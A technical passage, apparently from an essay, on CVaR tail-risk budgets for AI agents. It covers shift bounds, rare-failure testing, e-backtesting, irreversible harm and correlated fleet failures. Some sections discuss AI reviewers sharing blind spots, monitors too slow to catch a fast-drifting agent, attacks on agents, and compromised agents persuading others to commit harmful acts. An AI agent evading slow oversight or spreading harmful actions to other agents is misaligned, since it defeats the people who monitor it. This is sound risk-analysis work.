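Suppose a payment limit fixes M at $100,000 for the thousand-run agent. In the worst case for ε = 0.002, two of the ten runs in the tail lose $100,000, and the other eight are the old worst eight, which average $12,875. This puts the ceiling on CVaR at $30,300, compared with $30,500 from the simpler bound. Pariente and Indelman also prove a floor, which for the same ε is $6,700, the CVaR if two of the $20,000 losses disappear. A change that affects one run in 500 could lower CVaR by about a third or almost triple it.

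If ε reaches 1 − β, maximum losses can fill the entire tail, so the upper bound on the new CVaR is M regardless of the old CVaR. At β = 0.99, this takes a change in one run in a hundred.

Liang and Luo (2023), in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, show that moving a share ε of the probability from the smallest losses to the maximum loss gives the worst case for CVaR and every other risk measure that rises when losses rise. Switching to another such measure therefore doesn't remove the problem, although that measure may change less than CVaR does.

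Pariente and Indelman wanted to save computing time by sampling from a simple distribution instead of an expensive one. In their test, they replaced a mixture of several bell curves with a single bell curve, both cut off at −1 and 1. Drawing the samples and computing the bounds was about three times faster than working with the mixture directly. The tail was the worst 20%, so an ε of 0.002 would put only 1% of the weight on the maximum, compared with 20% at β = 0.99. They also estimated ε by simulating both distributions. A developer cannot simulate next month's deployment, so they have to assume a value for ε.

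Their version for finite samples adds a term for sampling error to ε. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.039, nearly four times the tail probability of 0.01 at β = 0.99, so the upper bound is M even if the distribution hasn't changed. The bound falls below M only after about 15,000 runs. This is partly because ε covers the whole distribution, including harmless outcomes. Pariente and Indelman give a more general formula in which the gap can vary with the size of the loss, which would help a developer who has reason to think the change is mostly among small losses.

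### A harm that was not in the old data

The next table applies each bound to four changes in the thousand-run agent, whose CVaR was $10,500. For the bound based on M, it uses the simpler form and sets M to $100,000.

| What changes, per 1,000 runs | New CVaR | Ceiling from density ratio | Ceiling from Wasserstein distance | Ceiling from share of runs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs lose $20,000 instead of five | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,500 | $60,500 |
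| The five $20,000 losses grow to $22,000 | $11,500 | None | $11,500 | $60,500 |
| Every run costs $10 more | $10,510 | None | $11,500 | $100,000 |
| Two harmless runs now lose $100,000 | $30,300 | None | $30,500 | $30,500 |

The density ratio gives a ceiling only in the first row. In the others, a loss that had zero probability before has a positive probability in deployment, so the ratio is infinite no matter how rare that loss is. Deo notes that divergences, too, are finite only if the new distribution adds no outcomes. If the $100,000 loss was always possible and the test missed it, the ratio would be finite, but nobody would know its value, and the old CVaR at the thinner tail mass would depend on a loss that the test never recorded. Either way, the developer can't calculate a ceiling from the old data.

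The other bounds still hold when a new harm appears, but only if we have some information about it. The Wasserstein bound in the last row requires knowing that the new losses add $200 per run on average. The bound based on M requires knowing how often the new harm occurs and how large a loss it can cause. With $1,500 of room in the budget and M at $100,000, the agent stays within its limit if the new harm affects no more than about one run in 6,700. A test of 1,000 runs would usually miss a harm that rare.

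It is possible to allow for both kinds of change together. Suppose that known outcomes become at most r times likelier and a share δ of runs suffers a new harm of at most M. The new harm takes up δ of the tail, and known outcomes fill the remainder, so

new CVaR ≤ (δ / (1 − β)) × M + (1 − δ / (1 − β)) × old CVaR at tail mass (1 − β − δ)/r

With r = 2, δ = 0.001 and M = $100,000, the bound is $28,000, because one tenth of the tail is at $100,000 and nine tenths is at $20,000. Some methods for choosing a safe control setting start from such bounds. To use the formula, a developer must at least write down separate guesses for familiar failures and for new ones, which a single density ratio would combine.

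None of this helps with a harm left out of the loss, such as the leak of medical records mentioned earlier. Someone first has to assign the leak a loss value, and that value may well set M.

### Losses with no maximum

If losses have no upper limit, a change in any share of runs, however small, can raise CVaR by any amount, because the loss in those runs can keep growing while their probability stays fixed. At β = 0.99, for example, one run in a million that costs $1 billion adds about $100,000 to CVaR, and one that costs $10 billion adds about $1 million.

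A payment limit that the software enforces gives a real M for payment losses. A maximum is much harder to set for physical damage or the consequences of a cyberattack, and a figure chosen because anything larger seems implausible is a guess about the outcomes that matter most. M also applies to a single run here, so the maximum for a month is far higher if many runs can fail together.

Mathematicians usually replace the maximum with a moment condition, which limits the average of the losses raised to some power p above one. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a condition in its guarantees for heavy-tailed losses. If losses are non-negative and the average of L^p in deployment is at most m, then CVaR is at most (m/(1 − β))^(1/p), because the tail contributes at most m to that average. For the thousand runs,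 the average squared loss is about 2 million, so the ceiling is about $14,200, compared with the actual CVaR of $10,500.

This improves on having no ceiling only if the condition holds in deployment, which the old data cannot establish. The one-in-a-million loss of $1 billion raises the average squared loss from 2 million to about a trillion. Mulumudi and colleagues also show that with heavy tails, a single observation can reverse a decision that minimises CVaR, even when one option is in fact clearly better. This is unlikely, but its probability shrinks slowly as data accumulate.

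### Covering shifts that have not happened yet

A developer who knows how a change in conditions affects losses can sometimes guard against changes that never occurred in the data. Londschien's paper does this for prediction in new environments, using data from many others, such as hospitals or city districts. An existing method, anchor regression, penalises a model for the average error it makes in each environment. It squares these errors, averages them over environments and multiplies the result by a penalty strength γ. If large shifts are rare, they barely affect that average, so guarding against them requires a large γ.

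CVaR anchor regression replaces the average of the squared errors with their CVaR, so the worst environments set the penalty. Londschien proves that the method's objective equals the worst expected squared error over a certain set of shifts. This set combines the shifts that ordinary anchor regression would cover under each reweighting of the environments that the dual form allows. With finitely many environments and a thin enough tail, the set contains every shift in the training data, and mixtures of those shifts, once γ is at least 1. A larger γ extends the set to shifts beyond those in the data.

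In one of the paper's examples, 90% of the training data has a shift of size 1 in one direction and 10% has a shift of size 3 in another. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shift, and this also protects against shifts of size 3 in the common direction, although none that large occurred there. With the tail set to the worst 10%, CVaR anchor regression covers the rare shift at γ = 1, so the model loses less accuracy on the common environments.

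The method can cover unseen shifts because it assumes that all relations between the variables are linear, that a new environment acts only by adding a shift, and that the noise has the same distribution as in the training data averaged over environments. A hospital with unusually noisy records could therefore have an error above the guaranteed limit, even if its shift lies inside the set. The guarantee limits the average squared error after a shift but, like the dual form, does not limit the new CVaR of individual losses.

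Londschien tried the method on New York taxi fares, training models on about 6 million trips from July 2019 and testing them on about 200,000 from April 2020, when the pandemic had changed the city. A thinner tail combined with a smaller γ reduced the average error in the worst tenth of pickup zones, at a similar overall error, for linear models, boosted trees and a neural network. This is encouraging, particularly because the proof covers only the linear models. But the test compares methods with one another and does not check whether the April errors stayed below a ceiling calculated from the July data. When the shifts have a regular elliptical shape, the method also has no advantage over ordinary anchor regression, and its estimates vary more.

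## What past data can and cannot show about the tail

The ceilings in the previous section all assume that the old CVaR is known. In practice a company estimates it from a limited number of runs, and at β = 0.99 a test of 1,000 runs leaves only ten in the tail. The limit can therefore be wrong even before deployment conditions change.

Suppose the agent from earlier sections loses $20,000 in 0.5% of runs, so that its true CVaR is the $10,500 measured in the test. If the company repeated the test with 1,000 new runs, it would see six or more of these losses about 38% of the time. Six would raise the measured CVaR to $12,400, and the agent would fail even though its true CVaR is within the $12,000 budget. If the true rate were 1% instead, the true CVaR would be $20,000, but about one test in fifteen would still contain five or fewer of these losses, and the agent would pass. READY's upper confidence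 bound is meant to prevent such passes.

### A test with no failures

A developer may also have seen no serious failures. Suppose each run loses either nothing or a fixed amount M, and n independent runs all lose nothing. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n.

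As with the pass-or-fail losses in the previous section, CVaR is pM/(1 − β) while failures are rarer than the tail. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a more general version: when losses of any size are rarer than the tail, CVaR is simply the average loss divided by 1 − β. At β = 0.99 that means multiplying by 100, so after n clean runs

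CVaR could be as high as 300M / n

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on CVaR is M, so the test has ruled out nothing. After 1,000, it is still 0.3M. The developer needs about 30,000 clean runs to certify a CVaR of 0.01M, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails. If M is $100,000, a looser CVaR budget of $12,000 takes only 2,500 clean runs. At β = 0.999, each of these results takes ten times as many runs.

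The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and that any failure would have been noticed. Thirty thousand runs on the same 300 prompts are much weaker evidence about failures that depend on the prompt than 30,000 independent runs would be. If the graders miss half of all failures, the bound doubles.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

A developer who cannot afford 30,000 runs may hope to learn about the largest losses from the merely large ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the rarest values, offers a method called peaks over threshold. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, describe how it works:

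1. Choose a threshold u that is high but below VaR, so that more runs exceed it than fall in the tail.
2. Subtract u from every loss above it. The results are the excesses.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. In this distribution, the probability that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). The parameter σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For heavy tails, ξ is 1/k, where k is the tail index from the previous section.
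4. Calculate CVaR from the fitted values:

CVaR = u + σ / (1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1) / ξ)

Here s is the share of runs above u divided by 1 − β. The justification is a theorem from the 1970s that, for almost every distribution used in practice, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

This method does not suit the thousand-run agent, because that agent's losses take only three values. A more suitable example is a hypothetical agent whose losses vary continuously, with 50 runs in 1,000 losing more than $1,000 and a fitted σ of $1,000. At β = 0.99, s is 5. The last column of the table gives the part of CVaR that comes from the worst 0.1% of runs, which is an average of one run in a test of 1,000.

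| Tail index k | VaR | CVaR | From the worst 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,100 | $5,700 | 26% |
| 2 | $3,500 | $7,900 | 34% |
| 1.5 | $3,900 | $12,700 | 48% |
| 1.1 | $4,700 | $52,200 | 81% |
| 1.01 | $4,960 | $502,000 | 98% |
| 1 | $5,000 | Infinite | |

As k approaches 1, VaR hardly changes, while CVaR grows without limit. We can see why by dividing the far tail into bands, each covering losses twice as large as the band before ($100,000 to $200,000, $200,000 to $400,000, and so on). Moving up one band doubles the size of the losses and divides their probability by 2^k, so it multiplies the band's contribution to the average by 2^(1 − k). With k = 2, each band adds half as much as the last, and the total is finite. With k = 1.1, each band adds 93% as much as the last, and the total is large. At k = 1 every band adds the same amount, and below 1 each band adds more than the last.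 Since there are infinitely many bands, the average is infinite in both cases.

A test cannot directly reveal that CVaR is infinite, because any finite list of losses has a finite average. The company would measure a finite CVaR that tended to rise as it added more runs. An enforced cap on losses makes CVaR finite, but when k is near 1, its value depends heavily on where the cap is set.

The tail index is also hard to estimate. The standard error of a fitted ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√N, where N is the number of excesses. If the fit gives k = 2 from 50 excesses, the 95% range for k runs from about 1.1 to 12. With σ held at $1,000, CVaR could be anywhere from $4,000 to $57,000. (In a real fit a higher ξ tends to come with a lower σ, which narrows the range somewhat.)

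Lowering the threshold u provides more excesses, but *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) warns that if u is too low, the Pareto approximation may fit badly and bias the estimate. Troop and colleagues derive a correction for this bias, which lets them use a lower threshold. In their simulations, the corrected estimates outperformed the alternatives. They also give a confidence interval that becomes accurate in large samples. Earlier intervals for the plain tail average required a finite variance, which for a Pareto tail means k above 2. The new interval still requires k above 1.

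*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the method while a system is still learning. The software has to choose the threshold repeatedly because ξ and σ depend on the system's current policy. A deployed agent has the same problem whenever someone changes its model or tools, because a tail fitted to one version may not describe the next.

Estimating the largest losses from smaller ones assumes that the same process produces both. This is plausible for the cost of a delayed shipment, but less so for an agent that usually loses money through small pricing errors and could lose far more by paying the wrong supplier. The pricing errors contain no information about how often the agent will pay the wrong supplier. Attempts to forecast rare outputs of language models from more common ones rely on a similar assumption.

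### Slow convergence and bad records

Mulumudi and colleagues also work out how fast an estimated CVaR approaches the true one when losses are heavy-tailed. If the power in their moment condition from the previous section is 1 + λ, with λ between 0 and 1, the error with n samples shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ)). They prove that no method can achieve a better rate without stronger assumptions. For a Pareto tail, λ has to be smaller than k − 1, so the error shrinks more slowly when the tail is heavier.

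Halving the error takes four times as many runs when λ = 1, eight times as many when λ = 0.5, and 64 times as many when λ = 0.2. The error bound is also proportional to 1/(1 − β), so raising β from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten.

Dependence between runs changes these rates only slightly, as long as it fades quickly from one run to later ones. It reduces the effective number of runs from n to about n/log n. But this result requires the loss distribution to stay the same throughout, so it doesn't apply when the distribution shifts.

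Wrong entries in the data add an error that does not shrink as the company adds runs. If a share ε of the records is corrupt, this added error is proportional to ε^(λ/(1+λ)). Cutting it tenfold requires cutting the share of bad records a hundredfold when λ = 1 and a thousandfold when λ = 0.5. In the thousand-run test, wrongly logging one harmless run as a $20,000 loss raises CVaR from $10,500 to $12,400, so the agent fails. Failing to log one $20,000 loss lowers CVaR from $10,500 to $8,600.

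Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator that limits the damage from corrupt data. It caps extreme values, divides the runs into blocks, estimates the tail in each block and takes the median. They concede that it isn't practical to compute for models with many parameters. Another problem, specific to safety, is that a real disaster in one block looks just like a corrupt entry, and the median discards both. It seems better to have a person check the largest losses, which is usually feasible with ten tail runs per thousand.

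### Testing where the bad runs come from

Complete runs are inefficient for studying the tail because most never reach the point where something goes badly wrong. Bourigault and colleagues consider cases where a tester can start an agent from any chosen situation, such as just after a tool has returned a wrong value. Their method, Tail-Influence Sampling, first runs a small pilot in every situation to build a rough model of how runs unfold. It then calculates how much the uncertainty about each situation affects the estimated CVaR and divides the remaining test budget among the situations in proportion.

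The best situations to test when estimating CVaR can differ a lot from the most common ones. In one illustration, the agent reaches two situations equally often, with the same average result and variance, but only one can lead to a result in the tail. The method runs 90% of the new tests in that situation. In a standard simulation in which software must cross a grid beside a cliff, the method reduced the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate by 76% compared with complete runs of the same total length, and by 41% compared with testing situations according to how often they occur.

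The method fails when the pilot misses a rare outcome, because it then assigns too few tests to the situations where they matter most. Bourigault and colleagues found this in workflows where language models answered multiple-choice questions and then reviewed their own answers. With six calls per run, the method's error for two of the six models was 1.38 and 1.77 times the error from spreading tests evenly. A safer version, which assigns half of the tests according to how often each situation occurs, reduced the error in both cases to less than a tenth of the error from spreading tests evenly.

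These experiments studied the worst 10% of runs, which is much easier than studying the worst 1%, and the language-model tests used stored responses. When the share of runs with any loss is smaller than the tail, CVaR is just a multiple of the average loss, so targeting the tail has no advantage over targeting the average. This was often the case on questions about financial reports, where a version that used the average did better in 15 of 16 settings. The same applies to an agent with a nearly clean record at β = 0.99. The tester can still gain by choosing where to test, but the pilot may well miss the failures entirely.

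### Checking a CVaR forecast against what happened

Once the agent is in use, the company can compare its recorded CVaR with the actual losses. In finance this is called a backtest, and banking supervisors require it. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) notes that some authors doubted whether anyone could backtest CVaR at all, because it is not elicitable.

A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule for which the true value, and only the true value, gives the lowest average score. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a rule. VaR is also elicitable for distributions where it is unique, using a rule that penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) credits the statistician Tilmann Gneiting with proving that no such rule exists for CVaR.

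No scoring rule can ensure that the true CVaR always gets the lowest average score. At β = 0.99, CVaR is $10,000 both for an agent that loses $10,000 in every run and for one that loses $20,000 in 0.5% of runs and nothing otherwise. If such a rule existed, a forecast of $10,000 would get the lowest average score for either agent. If each agent handled half of the runs, the overall average score would be the mean of the two separate averages, so $10,000 would still get the lowest score. But one quarter of the worst 1% of the combined runs would be $20,000 losses and the rest would be $10,000 losses, so the true CVaR would be $12,500.

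Requiring the forecaster to state VaR as well solves this problem. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) gives scoring rules for which the true VaR and CVaR together get the lowest average score. One part of such a rule scores the VaR forecast v alone. The other part compares the CVaR forecast with v + (L − v)⁺/(1 − β), the threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev applied to a single loss L.

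So the lack of elicitability has a fairly narrow consequence. Someone who has only two competing CVaR forecasts cannot rank them reliably by their scores on past losses. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) lists ranking forecasts and choosing between models among the uses of elicitability. But Fissler and colleagues point out that elicitability is irrelevant to testing whether a single forecast is compatible with the losses. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* cites work by Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely, who defined a separate property, "backtestability", that CVaR has. The paper itself proposes testing VaR forecasts at several levels in the tail, because their average approximates CVaR.

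Passing such a test is weak evidence that a forecast is good. Fissler and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 250 days of returns whose mean changed from day to day. The usual backtests tended to accept a forecast that ignored the daily changes, although a better-informed one was available. They therefore suggest comparing a bank's model with a standard one. They describe a lenient rule, under which the bank's model passes unless it is demonstrably worse, and a strict rule, under which it passes only if it is demonstrably better. The strict rule seems more sensible for an AI system after a major change, because there will be few new losses and the lenient rule is then easy to pass.

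Scores are also poor at assessing the most extreme part of the distribution. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that two forecasts can have nearly the same expected score and still differ far out in the tail. It also cites *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) for the finding that some tail properties are not elicitable. A good score for a model's CVaR forecast at β = 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that its forecast at β = 0.999 can be trusted.

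### How long a doubling goes unnoticed

A company watching for a shift does not want to wait for a fixed test period to end. Qiuqi Wang and two co-authors developed e-backtesting for this purpose, and it works like a series of bets against the forecast. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and before each run bets a fraction λ of it that the forecast is too low. After the run, the stake is multiplied by 1 − λ + λe, where

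e = (L − VaR)⁺ / ((1 − β) × (CVaR − VaR))

and VaR and CVaR are the forecasts. If both forecasts are right, e averages 1, so the bets gain nothing on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the tester looks.

For the thousand-run agent, e is 200 after a $20,000 loss and zero otherwise. If large losses still occur at their old rate of one in 200 runs, e averages 1. A tester who suspects the rate has doubled should bet about 0.5% of the stake on each run. Each large loss then doubles the stake, and each run without one shrinks it by 0.5%.

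In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) calculated how many runs such a test needs. The table gives their simulated results for losses of 0 or 1, where the tester wants an 80% chance of the stake reaching 20. The failure rate ends at 1% for β = 0.99 and at 0.1% for β = 0.999.

| Increase in failure rate | Runs needed at β = 0.99 | Runs needed at β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,394 | 25,024 |
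| 67% | 4,328 | 42,082 |
| 43% | 7,549 | 80,089 |

Their approximate formula, which counts an alarm only if the stake is above 20 at the end of the test, gives 3,123 and 31,246 runs for a doubling. A conventional fixed-length test with a single look at the data needs about 1,800 runs at β = 0.99, so being able to look at any time requires about a third more runs. Small increases are far harder to detect. An 11% rise in the failure rate takes about 86,000 runs at β = 0.99.

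When the failure rate doubles, the tester needs enough runs to produce about 25 failures, at either tail level. As a rule of thumb, the same count applies to other rates, so if failures go from one in 10,000 runs to two in 10,000, the tester needs about 125,000 runs.

The thousand-run agent fits the table exactly, since its large losses double from 0.5% to 1% of runs, making the forecast gap between CVaR and VaR half the true gap. The company would take about ten weeks to notice the change at 1,000 runs a month, and less than a day at 100,000. At either volume, the agent would by then have caused about 24 losses of $20,000, or $480,000 in total. Higher volume also makes slow reporting more expensive. If customers take two months to report a wrong payment, an agent with 100,000 runs a month will have caused about 2,000 large losses before the first report arrives.

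Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that, for a given understatement of the tail, the test's expected growth is highest when losses come in only two sizes. In their simulations, when losses above VaR followed a generalized Pareto distribution with k = 5 and the forecast put their average excess over VaR at half its true value, even 6,000 runs, the most they simulated, gave less than an 80% chance of an alarm.

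Their forecasts were also wrong from the first run. A shift that comes after a long quiet period can take longer to detect, because the standard betting rules base each bet on the whole history and so raise bets slowly. In simulations where the forecast was right on average but too low at dangerous moments, the test often gave no alarm within 6,000 observations. Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend rules that use only a recent window, such as the last 50 observations. A developer who knows the date of a change can also restart the test on that day.

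The method needs a VaR forecast, which a company that only tracks a CVaR limit may not have recorded. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, remove this requirement by calculating the stake for every plausible VaR and using the lowest. The guarantee against false alarms still holds for independent losses from an unchanging distribution and for losses that follow a particular type of time-series model. Using the lowest stake favors the forecaster, so alarms would probably come later.

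No number of test runs is enough to check a CVaR forecast for every possible loss distribution. Oestmann and Dickhaus show that for any test length, there are loss distributions whose CVaR is many times the forecast, yet the test will almost certainly fail to detect the difference. As with the one-in-a-million losses in the previous section, the excess comes from an enormous loss that is too rare to show up during the test. Knowing the maximum loss rules out such cases, and the clean-record formula then gives the number of runs required.

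## Irreversible harm and shared models

The previous two sections covered how well anyone can measure CVaR. A more basic objection is that a tail budget is the wrong kind of limit for some harms. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the strongest theoretical case for this objection, focusing on irreversible harm and on faults that hit many deployments at once. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but speak only for themselves. They call the monograph preliminary, and they chose its numbers to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data.

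### Why review and reversal may not be enough

Nagaraj and Lee note that a bank can hold capital against a loss of money but no reserve can undo a data leak, so they ask which safeguards would make an agent acceptable. An organisation lists the harms it cares about, such as lost money and exposed records, and gives each its own tail budget because there is no agreed way to convert one harm into another. It also caps the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. The acceptance set consists of all loss distributions that meet these limits.

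The main example is a simulated customer-service agent that can move money. The financial budget is $2,500 per session, and irreversible catastrophes, which are transfers that nobody can recover, may occur in at most 0.1% of sessions. Their median loss is $80,000. The organisation has reviewers who check as many of the most suspicious actions as they have time for and stop 90% of the harmful ones they see. It also has measures that recover other losses or limit how much the agent can reach.

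When the financial limit was a VaR at β = 0.99, moderate amounts of both safeguards were enough to meet it. When Nagaraj and Lee switched to CVaR and kept the $2,500 budget, the agent exceeded it however much they increased the safeguards. Even with review at its most effective, about 0.066% of sessions, or 660 in a million, ended in an irreversible transfer. VaR does not capture losses this rare, and they are also within the 0.1% cap. But at $80,000 each, they add about $5,300 to CVaR, more than twice the budget.

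This result doesn't require a special assumption about irreversible acts, since the reviewers in this simulation could stop them. Nagaraj and Lee also make a stronger claim, that detection and reversal cannot meet a tail limit on irreversible harm no matter how many resources go into them. This claim rests on their axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible act and that only prevention reduces the harm. Prevention means that the agent cannot perform the act at all, for example because it lacks permission.

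The rest of the calculation is the same as for rare failures in the previous section, with the smallest possible loss θ in place of M, so CVaR is at least θp/(1 − β). With θ = $50,000 and a probability p of 0.59%, this lower bound is about $29,700. The simulated CVaR is about $148,000, because many transfers cost far more than $50,000. The formula doesn't include review or reversal, so a designer can work out before building anything that a $2,500 budget can't be met without prevention.

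### If review can stop the act

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the claim depends on the axiom. If review stops a share q of the irreversible acts, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q. The simulated CVaR falls by the same proportion if review stops large and small transfers equally well. Review would have to stop about 98.3% of the acts to reduce $148,000 to $2,500, and this would leave no room for any other financial loss.

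If reviewers stop 90%, CVaR is $14,800. A second, independent set of reviewers who also catch 90% would bring the total to 99% and CVaR to about $1,500, so detection would be enough to meet the limit. If the second set catches only half of what the first missed, CVaR is $7,400 and the agent fails to meet the limit.

Independence is doubtful if AI models do the reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs written separately by different people to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and also found substantial shared failure. A model that reviews the work of similar models may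 well miss errors it would have made itself.

Review must also be fast enough to stop an act. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a trading agent drifts towards a borrowing limit that it will reach in 20 seconds. Their monitor needs the equivalent of about 35 looks to detect the drift. This takes 3.5 seconds at ten looks a second, which leaves time to react, but over 17 minutes at one look every 30 seconds. Even the fast monitor would fail if the agent drifted ten times as quickly, because the agent would then reach the limit in two seconds. So a faster model could make a harm impossible to intercept even if the monitor stayed the same.

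Nagaraj and Lee assume that an irreversible act is instantaneous, so no one can intercept it. But an operator can often add time by holding a payment for an hour or requiring a confirmation. They count such delays as prevention because a delay changes what the agent can do, although a reviewer, not the delay itself, stops the bad payment. Their conclusion that only prevention works therefore partly follows from how they define prevention. It seems more useful to ask how long each act takes to become irreversible and what share of the bad cases review would catch in that time.

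Those shares need to be measured under the conditions that produce the worst outcomes. In the customer-service simulation, an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the share of harm that the organisation can recover from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the agent's reach by 2.5. Attacks make up 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, so a recovery rate measured on ordinary sessions can be badly wrong for the tail.

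The CVaR budget was the stricter limit when Nagaraj and Lee added prevention as a third safeguard. It required them to remove about 99% of the irreversible harm, while the cap on the probability of a catastrophe required them to remove about 90%. The CVaR budget therefore determined how much prevention the agent needed, although someone still had to take the permission away. They note that this ordering depends on the numbers. With a lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, the cap could be stricter.

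A tail budget cannot express a rule that an act must never happen. The simulated figures imply an average loss of about $250,000 per irreversible transfer, so a CVaR budget of $2,500 allows one such transfer in every 10,000 sessions. An organisation that finds this rate unacceptable can lower the budget, but any budget above zero allows some irreversible transfers. If the acceptable number is zero, a ban works better.

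### One fault in a thousand deployments

The other objection concerns failures that happen together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 deployments, each with a 0.5% chance per year of a failure that causes a loss of 1. At β = 0.99, each deployment has a CVaR of 0.5, since failures make up half of the worst 1% of its outcomes.

If the deployments fail independently, about five fail in a typical year and about 12 on average in the worst 1% of years, so the CVaR of the total loss is about 12. If all the failures instead come from one shared fault, everything fails in one year out of 200, for a loss of 1,000, and nothing fails in the other years. The CVaR of the total is then 500, although each deployment's own CVaR is still 0.5 and the average total loss is still five a year.

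In practice, only some of the failures are likely to come from a shared fault, which makes all the deployments fail together. The table keeps each deployment's failure probability at 0.005 and varies the share of that probability due to the shared fault.

| Share of failure probability from a shared fault | How often the shared fault occurs | CVaR of the yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | About 12 |
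| 1% | One year in 20,000 | About 17 |
| 10% | One year in 2,000 | About 60 |
| 50% | One year in 400 | About 256 |
| All | One year in 200 | 500 |

A developer can move down this table without changing any single deployment's loss distribution, for instance by switching customers from several models to one equally reliable model. Each deployment then has a density ratio of 1 and a Wasserstein distance of zero, so the ceilings described earlier correctly imply that its CVaR is unchanged. But those ceilings don't cover the CVaR of the total, which can rise up to fortyfold.

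Past data would help little either. If a shared fault accounts for 10% of the failure probability, an ordinary year has about 4.5 failures instead of 5, and a decade of records would look almost the same with or without the shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee note that the most important parameter in their own model is also the hardest to estimate, because an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none.

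The paper also proves a general version of the example. As a fleet grows, the independent part of the average loss per agent approaches its mean, while the part caused by a common shock does not shrink. In one simulation, covering losses at the 99% level required $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent for 256 agents that shared a model.

### What makes deployments fail together

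The most obvious reason deployments suffer losses together is a shared model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread to all of them. Losses can also coincide for other reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a court ruling that expands liability for AI companies. Such a ruling would raise losses across many businesses at once, whichever models they used.

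Using models from several companies may reduce the risk of shared failures less than people hope. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents in financial markets and found that sharing a provider did not predict whether two models would fail together. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds outside finance, although *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites separate work that also found errors becoming more correlated as models improve.

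If this is right, a model upgrade could make the fleet more dangerous even while it makes each deployment safer. Suppose an upgrade halves the failure rate in the example to 0.0025, which lowers each deployment's CVaR from 0.5 to 0.25, but raises the frequency of the shared fault from one year in 20,000 to one in 2,000. The CVaR of the total then rises from about 17 to about 56, and a test of any single deployment would show only the improvement.

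Agents that react to one another may have correlated losses even without a shared model. Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet in which every agent has its own model and its own independent shocks, but copies the average behaviour of the others more strongly when conditions are bad. The tail risk of the fleet's average loss then stays above its mean however many agents there are. They call stronger copying under stress a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals had, but began to follow it when they were told to maximise profit and following was profitable. An operator might therefore change how correlated a fleet is by rewriting a prompt.

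New connections between agents can have a similar effect. If each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average, for example through shared passwords, an outbreak dies out. Suppose the operator then lets agents message each other, and each compromised agent persuades another 0.4 on average to commit the same harmful act. The total is now 1.2, and in Nagaraj and Lee's model an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that persuaded agents can spread the problem by both routes. If they can only persuade others, the outbreak still dies out.

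### A budget for the whole fleet

A tail budget can still be used, as long as someone sets one for the whole fleet. In the thousand-deployment example, the independent deployments, at 12, would fall within a fleet budget of 100, while the fully shared fault, at 500, would exceed it. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limits at both the individual and aggregate levels. In their simulation, a large increase in the correlation between sessions breached none of the per-session limits, so only an aggregate limit could have detected it.

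It is hard to find anyone who can apply a tail-risk limit across firms that share a model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that individual firms cannot see a dependency they share with the rest of their sector or reduce it through their own controls. A model provider knows who its customers are but usually doesn't know what they lose. Insurers see losses across many firms. However, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers can't easily price correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider, even where they could absorb one large loss from a single client.

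Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the individual CVaRs, which is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 here. This holds whatever the correlations, even if every deployment fails at once. A regulator who wanted to keep the total's CVaR within 100 could therefore give each deployment a budget of 0.1, which allows a failure rate of 0.1% a year.

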